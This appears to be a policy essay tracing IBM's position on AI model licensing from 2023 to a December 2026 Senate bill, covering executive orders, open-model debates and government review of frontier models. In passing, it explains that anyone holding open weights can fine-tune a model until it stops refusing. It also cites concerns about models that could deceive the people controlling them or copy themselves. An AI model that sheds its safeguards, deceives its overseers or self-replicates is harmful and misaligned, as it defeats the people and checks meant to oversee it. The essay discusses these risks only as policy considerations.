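Large companies might also have influenced the tests that a licence required. In 2023 many of the people who knew how to test the most capable models worked for the companies that made them, so a new agency would have had to hire them or ask their employers for advice. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had already formed an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Rules that they helped to write might well have assumed that a developer keeps its model on its own servers, monitors how customers use it and can switch it off, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

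This is a serious risk, but IBM's approach carries it too. That approach also depends on technical standards, some of which the AI Alliance intended to develop. Congress could require the agency to use outside scientists, as Marcus had suggested for his own scheme. The companies would still have some influence, but less than if they wrote the tests themselves.

### Open models and misuse

IBM's argument is strongest on open models. Altman's exemption for small developers would not have helped Meta, which is one of the world's largest companies and published some of the best open models of the time. Meta could easily have paid for an application, but an agency that insisted on being able to withdraw a model later would have had to refuse to license an open one. The companies selling access to closed models would then have lost a free competitor.

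How soon open models would have needed a licence would have depended on where Congress set the threshold. Under Altman's plan, Llama 2 probably would not have needed one. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which gave GPT-4 as an example, open models could have improved much less before needing a licence.

The reason to be strict is that people can remove an open model's safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it a little more, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk of publishing weights. David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, told O'Brien that people could already use existing models to disrupt elections with disinformation campaigns.

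Mark Surman, who ran the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, defended open models at the sixth forum. He accepted that AI posed future security risks but told Miller that it was a "red herring" to tie them to open source, because many people looking at a system will find and fix its faults. This has often been true of ordinary software, whose users want the repairs, and it also helps a bank that wants its open model to be secure. But someone who has removed a model's safeguards to misuse it will not install an update that restores them.

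Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, noted that closed models carry risks too. He also told Miller that most people at the sixth forum thought liability should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The developer of an open model has its best chance to prevent harm before it publishes the weights, which is also when a licensing agency would make its decision.

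## The October 2023 executive order and IBM's position since

On 30 October 2023, less than seven weeks after Krishna attended Schumer's first forum, President Biden signed an executive order on AI without waiting for Congress. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. To impose duties on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make demands of private companies for national defence.

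### What developers had to report

Those duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model might do so by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks, or deceiving the people meant to control it. The definition also covered models that could easily be modified to do these things, even if their developers had added safeguards.

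The order told agencies to develop tests for such abilities. In the meantime, it used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in, and the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster of that size, running non-stop at its theoretical limit, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

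A developer above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planning to train, who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on these tests, the developer had to report any it had already run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. Altman had suggested in May that a licence should depend partly on whether a model could copy itself.

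These rules did not require developers to wait for permission or allow the government to block a release. If a model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer had to report the result and any precautions it had taken, and could then release the model. The scheme was therefore compulsory reporting, not licensing. The interim rule was weaker still, because it covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for a danger apparently had nothing to report about it.

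Biden made the order sound stricter than it was. In the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and share "rigorous independent test results". The reporting rules did not require companies to prove safety or use independent testers. Someone who heard only the speech could easily have thought Biden had introduced licences.

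### Federal purchasing and open models

The order also covered uses of AI, mainly the government's own. It required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, an agency would have to check the quality of its data, test for discrimination, tell people it was using AI, keep monitoring the system and let them ask a human to reconsider a decision. The budget office also had to advise agencies on applying these practices to AI they bought and on independently checking sellers' claims. AI in national security systems was exempt.

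This was close to precision regulation, applied to the government's own use of AI. An agency that used AI to screen applicants for benefits would have had much the same duties that IBM wanted for a bank that used it to screen applicants for loans.

The order deferred a decision on open models and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting the open models then available. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. IBM could welcome the finding, but the advice left open the possibility of later restrictions, so it did not endorse Krishna's view that the government should never require a licence.

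### IBM's reaction

Krishna attended the White House signing and published a statement the same day, *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He called the order's focus on federal purchasing "critical", because the government buys so much that it "can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". He also said IBM was "uniquely positioned" to help agencies adopt AI responsibly, so he was praising rules for a market IBM hoped to sell in.

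Krishna welcomed the order's support for research on foundation model safety, but said open innovation was the best way to address safety concerns. He argued that a wide range of developers and academics would advance the science faster and foster competition. His argument is plausible for finding faults. But the order also called for developers to report how they protected their weights from theft, and such protection is pointless for weights that anyone may download. Krishna did not discuss this conflict. He asked Congress for a "risk-based approach" with "firm guardrails", but did not say what the guardrails should be.

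He did not mention the reporting requirements, the part of the order closest to a licence. A guest at a signing ceremony has good reason to talk about the parts he likes, so leaving them out doesn't show that IBM objected.

Krishna seems to have accepted the order's reporting duties. Gairola (2023), in *IBM CEO Says All AI Regulations, Even President Biden's Latest Executive Order*, reported on 8 December that he had told CNBC he supported making companies disclose safety test results to the government. Gairola was paraphrasing, but also quoted Krishna as saying that "having safeguards is better than having no guardrails". Krishna worried that companies might have to publish proprietary methods, which the order did not require. So at the end of 2023 IBM was willing to accept compulsory reporting, but still opposed making developers ask for permission.

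### Revocation and the state laws

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts. Padilla left IBM soon afterwards, and Krishna has made the company's later statements on the subject.

By October 2025 the debate had shifted to state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had tried and failed to get Congress to impose a moratorium on them. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said he was "actually sorry" about the failure and explained that IBM had long wanted federal legislation. His position partly matches Montgomery's request in June 2023 for a federal law that would override state ones.

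But her federal law would have required impact assessments. When Axios asked Krishna which AI rules the federal government should impose, he named none. He said existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could already stop people who misused AI on purpose. Such laws work after the event and do not make a bank test its lending model for accidental bias. With only those laws in place, a moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with IBM's own proposals. Axios condensed the interview, so Krishna may have said more, but in the published version he asks for much less regulation than IBM did in 2023.

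### The June 2026 order

In the spring of 2026 the federal government was reviewing models from companies including Google and Microsoft for national security risks. In an interview that PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026) dates to 5 May, Krishna said the reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks". He warned against a "bloated bureaucracy", according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. He also repeated IBM's old argument that regulators in banking, healthcare and telecoms should deal with how their industries use AI, but he now presented it alongside government review of the models themselves.

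Trump signed his own order on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

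Thirty days is roughly as fast as Krishna wanted. However, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order does not limit how long access can be restricted to those partners.

Trump's order also says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a compulsory permit system would need either an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Biden's order had required reporting but left testing to the developers. Under Trump's, government experts could examine a model if its developer chose to give them access. The NYU centre considered the new benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

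IBM applauded the order the same day. Krishna's *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) discussed cybersecurity and the need to secure open-source software but did not mention the government's access to models. As in 2023, he was more forthcoming in an interview. At an Axios event in New York on 3 June, he said the order had hit the "Goldilocks spot", with light regulation and no big new bureaucracy (Axios, *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order*, 2026). According to a transcript, CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he wanted guardrails that let the government step in when it had evidence that something "may be too dangerous".

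Krishna also called the scheme "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", in remarks transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*. He said this was because it is hard to refuse a president and because the government could stop buying from a company that did not take part. The order contains no such penalty, so this was Krishna's reading of how officials would enforce it. In 2023 he had praised federal purchasing as a way to improve how agencies use AI, but he now saw it as a way to make developers submit their models for review.

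### A licence in practice?

The next few weeks supported his reading. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which Padilla had once run there, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

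In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the story.

Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. When he wrote on 13 October, the administration still had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Two think tanks made the same charge, the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

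They have a good case, because the administration had in effect attached conditions to GPT-5.6 and withdrawn permission for two Anthropic models. But developers had no legal duty to apply, and no public criteria from which to learn in advance what they had to show. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime, "arbitrary" and imposed after the event. Its writer suspected that the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models mattered more than any danger. If so, a law with published tests could reduce this fault in the informal system.

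### Does IBM's support fit its objections of 2023?

Krishna's praise for the 2026 order is partly consistent with his earlier warning that a licence would raise costs and hurt small companies. The order did not create a licensing agency, and government experts would carry out the cyber tests, so a small developer would not have to pay for them. Krishna praised the order before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic and before OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, so his praise is not evidence that he approved of either.

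The order fits less well with IBM's case for open models. It has no exception for them, and a developer cannot publish weights while limiting access to trusted partners, so it would have to withhold them until the government was satisfied. Krishna still called open innovation "the foundation of technological advancement" after a White House roundtable on AI exports, The American Bazaar reported. But in his recorded remarks on the order, he does not explain how an open model would go through the process.

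Precision regulation is the IBM position hardest to reconcile with the 2026 order, which selects models by their capabilities, before any customer has chosen a use. Krishna accepted that the government may step in when a model looks too dangerous, and in doing so he accepted much of what Hirono had told Montgomery about the limits of regulating uses.

He may have changed his mind for the sensible reason that models got better at breaking into computers. IBM also had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Krishna said a $1 billion government investment would help build the company's planned quantum chip foundry in Albany, New York. His remark about how hard it is to refuse a president presumably applied to IBM too.

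Others continued to make Krishna's 2023 argument. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a licensing regime could become a "competitive moat" around established companies.

### The MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing advanced models and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. In their view, the bill would in effect make the administration's current practice official.

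| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those with advanced cyber capabilities | Advanced models |
| The developer's part | Must report plans, security and test results | May give the government early access | Must get approval before release |
| Who tests | The developer | The government | Independent verification organisations |
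| Power to refuse | None | None in the text | Yes |

Two rival proposals in the House would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Krishna asked in 2023 for developers to be liable, so IBM might like that part. None of the three would override stronger state laws, as IBM has wanted since 2023.

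The MONITOR Act was two days old on 5 December, and it is unclear whether IBM has taken a position on it. The bill is much closer than the 2026 order to what Krishna opposed in 2023, because it would make approval a legal requirement and create a regulator to grant it. If IBM still holds Krishna's 2023 position, it should oppose the bill. But Krishna has more recently complained about slow reviews and large bureaucracies, and Congress could address at least the slow reviews by writing a deadline into the law. IBM would then have to say whether it objects to the government deciding which models companies may release, or only to the delay.
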